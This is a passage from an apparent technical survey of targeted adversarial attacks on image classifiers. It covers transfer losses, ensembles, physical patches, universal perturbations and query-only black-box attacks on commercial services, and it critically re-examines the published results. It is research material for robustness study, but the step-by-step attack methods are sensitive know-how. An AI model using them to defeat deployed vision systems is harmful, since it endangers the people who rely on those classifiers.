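*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies another weakness of the raw logit loss: it doesn't suppress the original class, whose logit can rise along with the target's. The paper's Balanced Logit Loss therefore takes both logits into account. Its Adversarial Optimization Scheme instead transforms the logits before passing them to a loss, as temperature scaling does. This is meant to keep the gradient from vanishing under cross-entropy and from growing too large under the Poincaré and triplet loss. The paper tests its methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reports considerable improvements in targeted transfer.

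Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, looked for one rule that would suit every source model. They found that the standard deviation of the logits differs between networks, and that the largest logit's lead over the average differs between images. Their method divides all the logits by

$$C = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\sigma T}$$

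and then applies cross-entropy. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current image's logits, and $T$ is 2. If the largest logit is 30 above the mean and the standard deviation is 3, then $C$ is 5, which has the same effect as a temperature of 5.

Once the target class has the highest logit, dividing the logits by $C$ puts the target's logit exactly $\sigma T$ above the average. With a standard deviation of $\sigma = 3$ and $T = 2$, this gap is 6. Images with the same standard deviation therefore get the same gap, but differences in scale between networks remain. If a network's logits were all twice as large, $C$ would stay the same and the gap would be 12.

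Dividing by $\sigma T$ alone would cancel the scale. Weng and colleagues also tested this, and it mostly did slightly worse than a fixed temperature of 5. They explain that the standard deviation grows as the target's logit rises, so the division eventually makes the probabilities too even.

### Which objective leads

No objective has a clear lead. The closest matched comparison of the newer losses is in Weng and colleagues' 2024 paper, which kept the images, budget, 300 steps and input variation the same. The figures are average targeted success rates over sixteen networks:

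| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-50 with adversarial training | From DenseNet-121 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 34.8% | 55.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 5 | 37.3% | 58.8% | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Temperature 10 | 37.1% | 57.6% | 25.7% | 9.3% |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 37.1% | 58.5% | 25.4% | 9.5% |
| Standard deviation only | 36.3% | 57.0% | 25.3% | 9.4% |
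| Normalised calibration | 37.8% | 60.6% | 26.1% | 9.4% |

Normalised calibration comes first for three of the four source models, but by no more than 1.8 points. Another comparison in the same paper reports 59.6% for it from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 25.3% from DenseNet-121, apparently for the same attack. The second figure would put it behind both fixed temperatures on DenseNet-121. The comparison also omits VGG-16 as a source model and leaves out the angle loss, which, combined with a temperature of 5, had given the best result from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 in 2023.

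The averages include the source model itself, on which the attack nearly always works. When Inception-v3 is the source, that success contributes about 6 of the 9 percentage points, and the raw logit loss succeeds only about 3% of the time on the other fifteen networks. The choice of source model therefore affects transfer far more than the choice among these losses.

Other parts of the attack also matter more than the objective. With the raw logit loss and ResNet-50 as the source, replacing simple random resizing with a method that also mixes in features from clean images raised the average from 24.7% to 58.2%. Switching from the raw logit loss to normalised calibration added at most 4.2 points in each of the seven set-ups tested from ResNet-50. The switch slightly lowered the average for all four source models in the set-up that computes gradients on several darkened copies of the image.

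The losses can still improve a strong attack. In the 2024 paper's best attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which used a modified form of feature mixing, normalised calibration raised the success rate from 90.6% to 95.9%. But a better loss doesn't solve the hardest cases. In 2023, Weng and colleagues tested three losses with a method that renders the image on 3D objects. When the attacks were made on ResNet-50, neither of two adversarially trained Inception networks labelled more than 1.7% of images as the target with any of the losses.

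Some later papers keep an established loss and add to it. *Everywhere Attack* shows results for its method combined with ordinary cross-entropy. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, which concerns satellite and aerial images, adds a smoothness penalty to the raw logit loss to discourage fine-grained noise. Because such methods change more than the loss, a high success rate doesn't show that the loss is better.

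Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compare more than a hundred transfer attacks on a common benchmark. They use the same 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, usually, ResNet-50 as the source model. Targeted attacks run for 300 steps. Some published methods fail to beat established baselines under these matched conditions, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that earlier comparisons were unfair.

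By default, however, their benchmark tests each new loss in a plain momentum attack, without methods from other categories such as random resizing. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum alone made little difference to the poor transfer of targeted attacks, while random resizing alone improved it substantially. A ranking of losses in the plain attack may therefore not hold for the stronger combinations an attacker would use.

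## Making one perturbation work across models, views and images

A perturbation computed on one network, from one photograph and at one exact alignment of pixels often fails anywhere else. Attackers deal with all three problems in the same way, by lowering the target's average loss over many cases at once. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f$ for a source model, $v$ for a view (anything that alters the image before the classifier receives it, such as resizing or being photographed) and $L$ for any of the targeted losses above. The attack then solves

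$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f,\,v,\,x}\big[L(f(v(x+\delta)),\, t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over whatever the attacker can't fix in advance and holds the rest constant. An attacker who doesn't know the model averages over models $f$, and one who is printing a sticker averages over views $v$ and images $x$. The average usually can't be computed exactly, so at each step the attack samples a few cases, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together.

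Suppose that increasing one pixel value would raise the target's lead by 3 units on one source model but lower it by 4 on a second. Increasing another value would raise the lead by 1 on both. An attack on the first model alone increases both values, but an attack on the two models' average lead decreases the first value and increases the second. With more models, effects specific to one model tend to cancel, while shared effects add up.

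### Several source models

Wang and colleagues describe three ways of combining source models. Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities in 2016, and Dong and colleagues later proposed averaging the logits or losses.

Whether the attack averages the models' probabilities, losses or logits affects which model has the most influence. Suppose the target class has probability 0.9 on one model and 0.01 on another. If the attack takes the cross-entropy of the averaged probability, the gradient weights each model's log-odds in proportion to $p_t(1-p_t)$, so about 90% of the weight falls on the model that the image already fools. If it averages the two cross-entropy losses, the factor of $1-p_t$ described earlier puts about 91% of the weight on the other model. With the raw logit loss, averaging logits and averaging losses are equivalent. A model's current probability then doesn't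 affect its weight, though a model with larger logits may still dominate.

Zhao and colleagues gave their source models equal weight. Attacking several networks worked much better than attacking one, with both cross-entropy and the raw logit loss, even when the held-out network resembled none of the sources. Inception-v3 was still the hardest network to transfer to.

Using several source models is not always enough. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the basic ensemble attack reached the target on 99% to 100% of images for ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 and on 40% for VGG-16, which were apparently its four source models. On each of four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, it succeeded on at most 0.9% of images. Its average of 26.2% over thirteen networks and defences so comes almost entirely from the source models. This attack used momentum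 but not random resizing, which Zhao and colleagues had included. The transformers also differ more from the source models than Zhao and colleagues' held-out networks did. Either difference could explain the failure.

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are a poor choice and that methods which adjust the weights or correct the gradients do better. Their figures give this little support. In the untargeted tests, equal weighting averaged 66.8%, and the four methods they cite averaged between 59.7% and 67.1%. In the targeted tests, SVRE, which corrects the average gradient using the differences between the models' gradients, reached 3.9% on the nine networks and defences outside the four sources, compared with 0.3% for equal weights. AdaEA, which adjusts the weights, stayed close to 0% on the same nine.

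MBA did far better, at 24.5% on the same nine. It fine-tunes a source network once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then attacks several networks drawn from that distribution. Using a wider variety of source models seems to have helped more than weighting a few of them more cleverly.

### Random resizing and other changes of view

With random resizing and padding, the attack computes each gradient on a randomly altered copy of the current image:

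$$x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(v(x'), t)\big)$$

At each step, $v$ has a fixed probability of resizing the image by a random amount and padding it to a standard size. The gradient passes back through the resizing, so the attack still changes the original pixels.

Translation smoothing gets a similar average more cheaply. If a network responds to a shifted image much as it does to the original, the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging over many shifts then amounts to blurring one gradient with a small grid of weights $W$:

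$$x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(W * \nabla_{x'} J(x', t)\big)$$

This takes one gradient per step, however many shifts the blur represents.

Zhao and colleagues found that smoothing alone helped targeted transfer as little as momentum alone did, and far less than random resizing. They explain that momentum steadies the direction of the steps but can't aim them more accurately at a class. They suggest that resizing does better than smoothing because its settings change at every step.

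One possible explanation is that part of the gradient depends on how one network's filters happen to line up with the image. In a plain attack, this part may recur at every step, and momentum preserves it. Resizing the image changes the alignment each time, so this part varies and tends to cancel out over hundreds of steps, leaving the part that makes the image resemble the target class at any size. When an attack combines momentum with resizing, momentum's running total also becomes an average over views, which may be why all three methods worked best together.

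The cancelling takes time. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, attacked ResNet-50 with only ten steps and measured targeted success on nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself. The average was 10.9% with momentum alone and 8.6% with random resizing. Nearly all of the first figure comes from ResNet-50, where momentum alone reached the target on 98.1% of images, compared with at most 0.2% on any other network. So after ten steps, resizing had not yet brought any visible benefit.

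Niu and colleagues instead average 20 gradients at each step, computed at slightly displaced points near the current image. The attack chooses the size of each displacement at random and takes its direction from the previous gradient, so that the points lie in promising directions but do not coincide. With ResNet-50 as the source model, this raised the targeted success rate on the other eight networks to between 3.4% and 28.6%.

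The comparison with plain momentum is uneven, because ten steps of 20 gradients use 200 gradients, while plain momentum uses ten. Running the older methods for longer may also be enough to match the 28.6% for transfer to DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack, with resizing, smoothing and momentum, reached 39.4% on that model after 100 gradients.

Object-based diverse input varies the view even more. At each step, it renders the adversarial image on the surface of a random 3D object, under a random viewpoint and lighting, and adds a noisy background. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, its success rate averaged 15% over the twelve networks and defences other than its source, ResNet-50. Everywhere Attack, which fills the image with many small regions so that the perturbation covers every part the network might rely on, averaged 36%. Adding variety to the views doesn't guarantee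 transfer. The self-universality attack, which is designed to make the perturbation work on a random crop as well as on the whole image, succeeded on every image with ResNet-50 but averaged only 3% on the other networks and defences.

In their text, Wang and colleagues credit Everywhere Attack with the best results on nearly every network and say that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better than the rest. But L2T, a method designed for untargeted attacks, has the highest figures in their table, averaging 53% on the same twelve networks. The entry for OPS, another untargeted method, looks like a mistake. It is listed at 36% to 49% against four defences on which no other attack in the table passes 3%. Those values are close to many of the benchmark's untargeted results, so they may be untargeted success rates, which count any error as a success.

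### Printed objects and stickers

A camera adds variation that the attacker can't control. Kurakin and colleagues had found that photographing a printed adversarial image often restored the correct label, especially after an iterated attack. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by putting the camera's effects inside the attack, a method they call expectation over transformation. With cross-entropy as the loss, it solves

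$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[J(v(x'), t) + \lambda\, d(v(x'), v(x))\big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible change, with no fixed limit on the change. The distance $d$ compares the original and perturbed images after the transformation, in a colour space designed to match human perception. Comparing them after the transformation matters for a solid object, because the attacker changes the colours of the surface but people see the object from a particular angle.

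For a flat image, $v$ rotates, rescales and shifts the picture, changes its brightness and adds noise. For a solid object, $v$ is a 3D renderer. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface texture $x$ plus a constant, so $v(x) = Mx + b$ for some matrix $M$ and vector $b$. The attack can therefore propagate the gradient from the pixels back to the texture with a matrix multiplication. At each step, it averages the loss over 40 renderings, reusing up to 80% of them from the previous step to save time and drawing new poses for the rest.

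Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with full access, choosing the targets at random. For 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the target label under an average of 96.4% of random transformations. They also simulated ten 3D objects, making a texture for each of 20 targets per object. The average across these 200 textures was 83.4%, though a few did much worse than the rest. Covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times greater for the 3D objects than for the flat images.

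They then added camera noise and the printer's colour errors to the transformations, 3D-printed two objects, and photographed each one 100 times from various viewpoints.

| Object | Target | Labelled as the target | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time. A caption in the paper calls the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", which overstates the 82%. The classifier mislabelled the baseball in 90% of photographs but labelled it an espresso in only 59%, so real-world variation made it much harder to produce the chosen label than to cause an error. The test covered two objects and one classifier, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

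Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their attack alters only a small area of the image but may alter it as much as it likes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the method as a variant of expectation over transformation. In the notation used here, the patch $p$ solves

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,v,\,l}\big[J(A(p, x, v, l),\, t)\big],$$

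where $A$ transforms the patch by $v$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. Because the average covers the images and locations too, the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. Earlier adversarial glasses for face recognition could also aim at any chosen person, but their makers had to design them for one wearer's face and one orientation.

Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker beside a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled a photograph of the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This result comes from a single photograph, and the confidence score does not measure how often the attack succeeds. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that such patches fooled various ImageNet classifiers, both with and without access to the models. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish a patch for anyone to print, and that defences built for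 small perturbations may not stop one this large.

*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses the method to build a set of patches for measuring robustness. It optimizes each patch over several source models, many images and random affine transformations (rotations, shifts and changes of scale), which combines all three averages in the general formula. It also describes a narrower attack, DT-Patch, which redirects only certain classes to chosen targets and is meant to leave the model's other outputs normal.

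### One perturbation for every image

A targeted universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that an attacker can add to almost any image to get the target label. Unlike a patch, it covers the whole image and stays within the budget. Most earlier work computed it directly by optimizing the average loss over a large collection of images.

Zhao and colleagues did without images altogether. They started from a uniform grey picture, with every value at 0.5, and ran 300 steps towards the target class with a budget of 16. They then added the resulting perturbation to 1,000 real images. After repeating this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they got the following average success rates:

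| Network | Cross-entropy | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Because the grey picture contains no object, the attack can't exploit features of a particular photograph and has to build up features of the target class. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations made with the raw logit loss looked more like the target class than those made with cross-entropy. They take the results as support for an earlier claim that a universal perturbation carries the dominant features and the image underneath acts like noise.

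That description suits VGG-16 much better than the other three networks. On ResNet-50, more than three quarters of attempts failed even with the better loss, although an ordinary attack, which computes a new perturbation for each image, succeeds almost every time on the model it was computed on. VGG-16 had been a poor source for transfer, however, so a network on which one perturbation works for many images may still produce perturbations that fail on other networks.

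### Training a generator for the target class

A generator is a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Training the generator takes a lot of computation, but each new image then needs only one pass through it, whereas an iterated attack needs hundreds of gradient steps per image.

The best-known example is TTP (transferable targeted perturbations, 2021), which trains a separate generator for each target class. The loss compares the source model's outputs for perturbed images with its outputs for real images of the target class. One term compares the overall distributions, and another compares which images the model treats as similar. Training also includes rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, so the generator averages over images and views. Weng and colleagues object that TTP needs real images of the target class and a lot of computation for training, and covering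 all of ImageNet this way would take 1,000 generators.

Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with their raw logit attack on ten target classes, with either ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths as source models.

| Source models | Budget | DenseNet-121: TTP | DenseNet-121: logit | VGG-16: TTP | VGG-16: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Four ResNets | 16 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
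| ResNet-50 | 8 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets | 8 | 63.2% | 92.6% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

At the larger budget with one source model, TTP leads by 4 to 6 points. Extra source models help the logit attack much more than TTP. With four ResNets and a budget of 8, the logit attack leads by 29 points on DenseNet-121 and 21 on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP gains less from extra models because it already learns the target's features well from its large training set. They also argue that TTP relies on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which are hard to fit within a small budget.

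Which attack needs less computation depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. At Zhao and colleagues' three seconds per image, the logit attack with one source model would take 50 minutes for 1,000 images. With four source models, each image needs 1,200 gradients instead of 300. If the attacker always wants the same target class, training and using a generator could eventually need less computation than attacking each image separately. Zhao and colleagues don't calculate how many images that would take, and they call for fuller comparisons of time, hardware and data.

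Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't overturn the earlier comparison, although it seems to reverse the ranking, with averages of 29.9% for TTP and 14.8% for the raw logit attack at a budget of 16. The benchmark runs the logit attack without random resizing. The attack also reached the target on only 57.2% of images on its own source model, so something other than poor transfer was limiting it.

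M3D, a later generator, averaged 46.8% in the same benchmark. It trains against two classifiers and lowers both the targeted loss and the largest disagreement between them. As with an ensemble, a perturbation that works on two models chosen to disagree is more likely to work on a third. M3D reached 89.2% on VGG-16 but only 32.5% on ViT, a standard vision transformer. It scored at most 3.5% against four of the five defences.

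More recent generators take the target as an input, so one network can serve many classes. AIM, from 2025, feeds the generator features from an extra picture of the target class. CGNC, from 2024, gets its information about the target from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AIM averaged 23.2%, below the older TTP, so using one network for many classes may make the attack less effective.

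Feature-distribution attacks also learn about the target class from extra data, but train small classifiers in place of a generator. For each chosen layer $l$ of the source model, one of these classifiers estimates whether the layer's features $F_l$ came from an image of the target class. The attack then perturbs the image step by step to minimize

$$J(F_l(x'), t) - \eta\, \frac{\|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_2}{\|F_l(x)\|_2}.$$

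The first term is the small classifier's loss for the target class, and the second, weighted by $\eta$, rewards moving the features away from those of the original image. A later version sums the loss over several layers and adds the source model's cross-entropy. With four layers and 1,000 possible targets, it needs 4,000 small classifiers.

This method's code wasn't public, so Zhao and colleagues could compare it with their own method only on images that started as random noise, with no limit on the change. The four-layer version, transferred from ResNet-50, reached 65.8% on DenseNet-121 and 48.1% on VGG-16. Plain cross-entropy, with no extra data or classifiers, reached 69.3% and 54.1%, and the raw logit loss did better still. The attack's extra training therefore brought no advantage in this setting, but the test doesn't show how it would compare on real photographs with a small limit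 on the change.

### Perturbations that outlast a model update

The second model may also be a later version of the first. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers that first learn ten classes, then ten more at each of nine updates. Each update changes how the model represents the old classes, so a perturbation aimed at one of them can stop working.

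SAE computes one universal perturbation from the first version of the model. The attacker never sees the later versions or any of the training data, but does know the names of all future classes, which is a generous assumption. One part of the loss uses the first model's probabilities to favour the target class over the others. The other part uses CLIP to reward a perturbation that moves images towards the target's name and away from the names of the other classes. The attack averages over public images of unrelated classes, which it rotates, rescales and shifts. It leaves out images that already contain something like the target, such as photographs of bicycles on a road when the target is "road".

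The measure of success is the share of images labelled as the target, averaged over all ten versions. A perturbation that always worked on the first version and never again would score 10%. These are the averages over nine ways of updating the model, with a budget of 32, twice the usual one:

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| UnivIntruder (also based on CLIP) | 32.5% | 2.1% |
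| Momentum attack | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| AIM | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| CGNC | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues report that SAE beats the mean of six other attacks by 31 points, but it beats the best of them by only 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100. Some of the six are also poor comparisons. CGNC, for example, scores so far below 10% that it must have failed on the first version too, so its failure has little to do with updates. Leaving out the first version lowers SAE's average to 35.5%.

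Most of the gain seems to come from CLIP, which serves as a second source model that the updates don't change. With only the first model's gradients, the CIFAR-100 score was 21.6%. Adding the CLIP-based part raised it by about 21 points, and filtering and altering the images added roughly 7 more.

Results vary widely between target classes. In Liu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100, the average ranges from 87% for "bicycle" to 18% for "cloud". It exceeds 50% for only five of the ten targets, although they write that it does so for all ten. They tested smaller budgets on "skyscraper", one of the easier targets, and the average fell from 77% at a budget of 32 to 54% at 16.

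## Reaching a target class through queries alone

An attacker who can only query a model can still push an image towards a chosen class. If the model returns scores, the attacker can measure how a small change to the image affects the target class's score. If it returns only a label, most small changes don't change the label, so the attacker has to start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class and gradually make it more like the original.

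### Measuring the margin without the logits

Many services return probabilities and keep the logits hidden, but an attacker can still compute the margin. Each class's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. The log-sum-exp is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

$$\log p_t - \log p_i = z_t - z_i$$

In the three-class example, the target's log-probability is −5.055 and the true class's is −0.055. The difference is −5, which is also the difference between their logits of 1 and 6.

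In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use this difference in their black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They present it as a new loss, though it equals the margin loss in exact arithmetic. They found the logarithm essential because one class often has nearly all of the probability.

An attacker can't compute the raw logit loss from probabilities alone, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rounding can also hide changes in the margin. If a service rounds to two decimal places, it reports 0.01 both before and after a change that raises the target's probability from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

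### Estimating a gradient from scores

ZOO estimates the gradient one input value at a time. It raises the value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. One full gradient for Inception v3 would take 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates 128 values at a time and searches for a coarse perturbation, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the image.

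Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this method in an untargeted attack on Inception v3, where it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images with a limit of 384,000 queries each. They tried the targeted version on only one image, a bagel that had resisted the untargeted attack, with "grand piano" as the target. It first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries. A single image chosen for its difficulty can't give a success rate, but it does show that the method can need millions of queries.

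Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once, in random directions. If $F$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

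Each direction counts in proportion to how much it raises $F$, and a direction that lowers $F$ counts in reverse. For example, suppose an image has two values and the true gradient is (3, −1), which the attacker can't see. With $\sigma = 0.01$, two random directions might give:

| Direction | Difference in $F$ | Estimate from this direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | 0.062 | (3.72, 1.55) |
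| (−0.4, 1.1) | −0.046 | (0.92, −2.53) |

The first direction alone gives the wrong sign for the second value. The average of the two estimates, (2.32, −0.49), has both signs right, and a signed step uses only the signs.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient of Inception v3 from 50 queries, or 25 pairs. So few directions give a very poor estimate. Its cosine with the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203} \approx 0.01$, and if all the entries of the gradient are about equally large, only about 50.4% of the signs will be right. This slight majority is enough because the input has so many values. In the earlier example, moving every value one step in the right direction changed a logit by 2.7, while a step along this estimate would change it by about 0.02 on average. Hundreds of such steps add up, and they also use momentum, which averages the estimates.

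The attack uses the target class's probability as $F$. The gradient of this probability points in the direction that lowers the target's cross-entropy fastest. It differs from the negative cross-entropy gradient only in size, which signed steps ignore. With randomly chosen targets and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale), the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images. It needed a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates.

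### Random search

An attack can also use the scores without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. For example, it keeps a change that moves the margin from −5 to −4.8, but if the next change moves the margin to −4.9, it discards that change and tries another.

Most random changes would be too weak to be useful, so the choice of changes matters. In the L-infinity version, the attack picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, moves every value in it to the top or bottom of the allowed range. The squares shrink as the search continues. If they first covered 5% of an Inception v3 image, they would go from 67 pixels wide to about 4 over a 10,000-query run.

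Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on ImageNet, their untargeted attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L-infinity method. They also claim an advantage for targeted attacks, though a smaller one. The attack doesn't use gradients, so a defence that hides them doesn't stop it.

### Starting from an image of the target class

When a model returns only its top label and that label's score, an attacker cannot see the target class's score until that class ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph of the target class. They repeatedly move it closer to the original image by tightening the limit on how far any pixel value may differ from the original. After each tightening, they raise the target's probability so that the image keeps the target label through the next one.

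They used this method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels with scores. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. This is a single example, and it took a budget of 0.1, twice that used in their ImageNet tests.

When the classifier returns only a label without scores, the starting point matters even more. Near the original image, every query returns the true class or some other wrong class, so the attacker can't learn from the result which direction leads to the target class. An untargeted attack can add random noise to the image until the label changes, but noise is very unlikely to produce one particular label out of 999. A targeted attack can instead start from a photograph of the target class, and then it only has to reduce the distance to the original image.

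The Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe each step as follows:

1. Move the current image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the model, and keep the new image only if it still has the target label.

If the border of the target's region is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should stay inside it. When far fewer do, the attack makes shorter moves. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the walk starts at an image of a Dalmatian and moves towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people see only a cat, but the network still labels the image as a Dalmatian.

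Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack gets nearly as close to the original image as a white-box attack does. On the ImageNet network VGG-19, its median squared distance for random targets was 1.7 times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, or about 30% more in plain distance. But the attack's untargeted version averaged 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many gradients.

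### Getting a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use rejected steps to estimate a direction. Their attack first finds the border by binary search between the current image and the original, and then makes small random changes there. Let $\phi$ be 1 if the model still gives the target label and −1 if it doesn't. The estimated direction is

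$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

This resembles the estimate from scores, with a vote in place of a measured difference. From a point on the border, the first direction in the earlier table keeps the target label and the second loses it. Averaging the first with the reverse of the second gives (0.8, −0.3), close to the direction of the true gradient (3, −1). The starting point must be on the border, because deep inside the target's region every vote would be 1 and the average would be noise.

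The attack then steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the image keeps the target label, and returns to the border by another binary search. For a ResNet-50 classifier with 224 by 224 pixel images, each binary search under the L2 distance takes about 26 queries. The first direction estimate uses 100 queries, and later ones use more.

Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack instead turns labels into a score. It adds noise to 50 copies of the image and counts how many get the target label. Each gradient needs 50 such scores, or 2,500 queries, which explains much of the difference in their results:

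| Outputs the attacker sees | Targeted success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row covers 100 images and the others cover 1,000.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks at equal cost

HopSkipJump allows a direct comparison of the two goals. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran both versions against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images and recorded the median distance from the original after a fixed number of queries:

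| Distance | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| L2 | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| L-infinity | Untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| L-infinity | Targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

These medians imply that, under the common L-infinity limit of 16/255 (0.063), the untargeted attack succeeds on at least half of the images after 1,000 queries, while the targeted attack succeeds on at most half even after 20,000.

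After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted images are 13 times as far from the original in L2 distance as its untargeted ones. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed only three times the untargeted distance to reach a random target. The networks differ, but most of HopSkipJump's gap probably exists because its search hasn't finished. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that the attack had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries. They also suspect that starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class can trap it in a poor local minimum.

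The gap is also large for a perturbation meant to work on any image. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, estimate such a perturbation from scores, using each image for at most two queries. With a budget of 0.05 on ResNet-50, the untargeted version fooled the network on 71% of new images after querying 40,000 images twice each. The targeted version used 4 million queries and reached 44% to 52%, depending on which of three classes was the target. (The paper's abstract gives 66% for targeted attacks on ImageNet, but this seems to be its MNIST result.)

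Willmott and colleagues limit the queries per image because a service can easily notice thousands of nearly identical images from one user. Price is another obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial classifier that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, their median attack would cost about $22 if the classifier returned all class probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only the top label.

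### Saving queries with a source model

An attacker who also has a source model can use its gradient as a first guess at the target model's gradient, then correct it with queries. Even a poor guess can save many queries. On Inception v3, a gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 to the true one is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random directions, which would take 5,400 queries. The saving may be smaller for targeted attacks, since two networks with similar gradients for leaving the true class often have different gradients for reaching a particular other class.

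*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies this idea to label-only attacks. It combines gradients from one or more source models with the directions that the attack estimates from labels, which takes slightly more queries per estimate. The paper reports significantly better results than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but this ranking doesn't show how many queries a targeted attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues object more generally that comparing attacks by query count leaves out the computation needed to train the source models, which is especially high for ImageNet.

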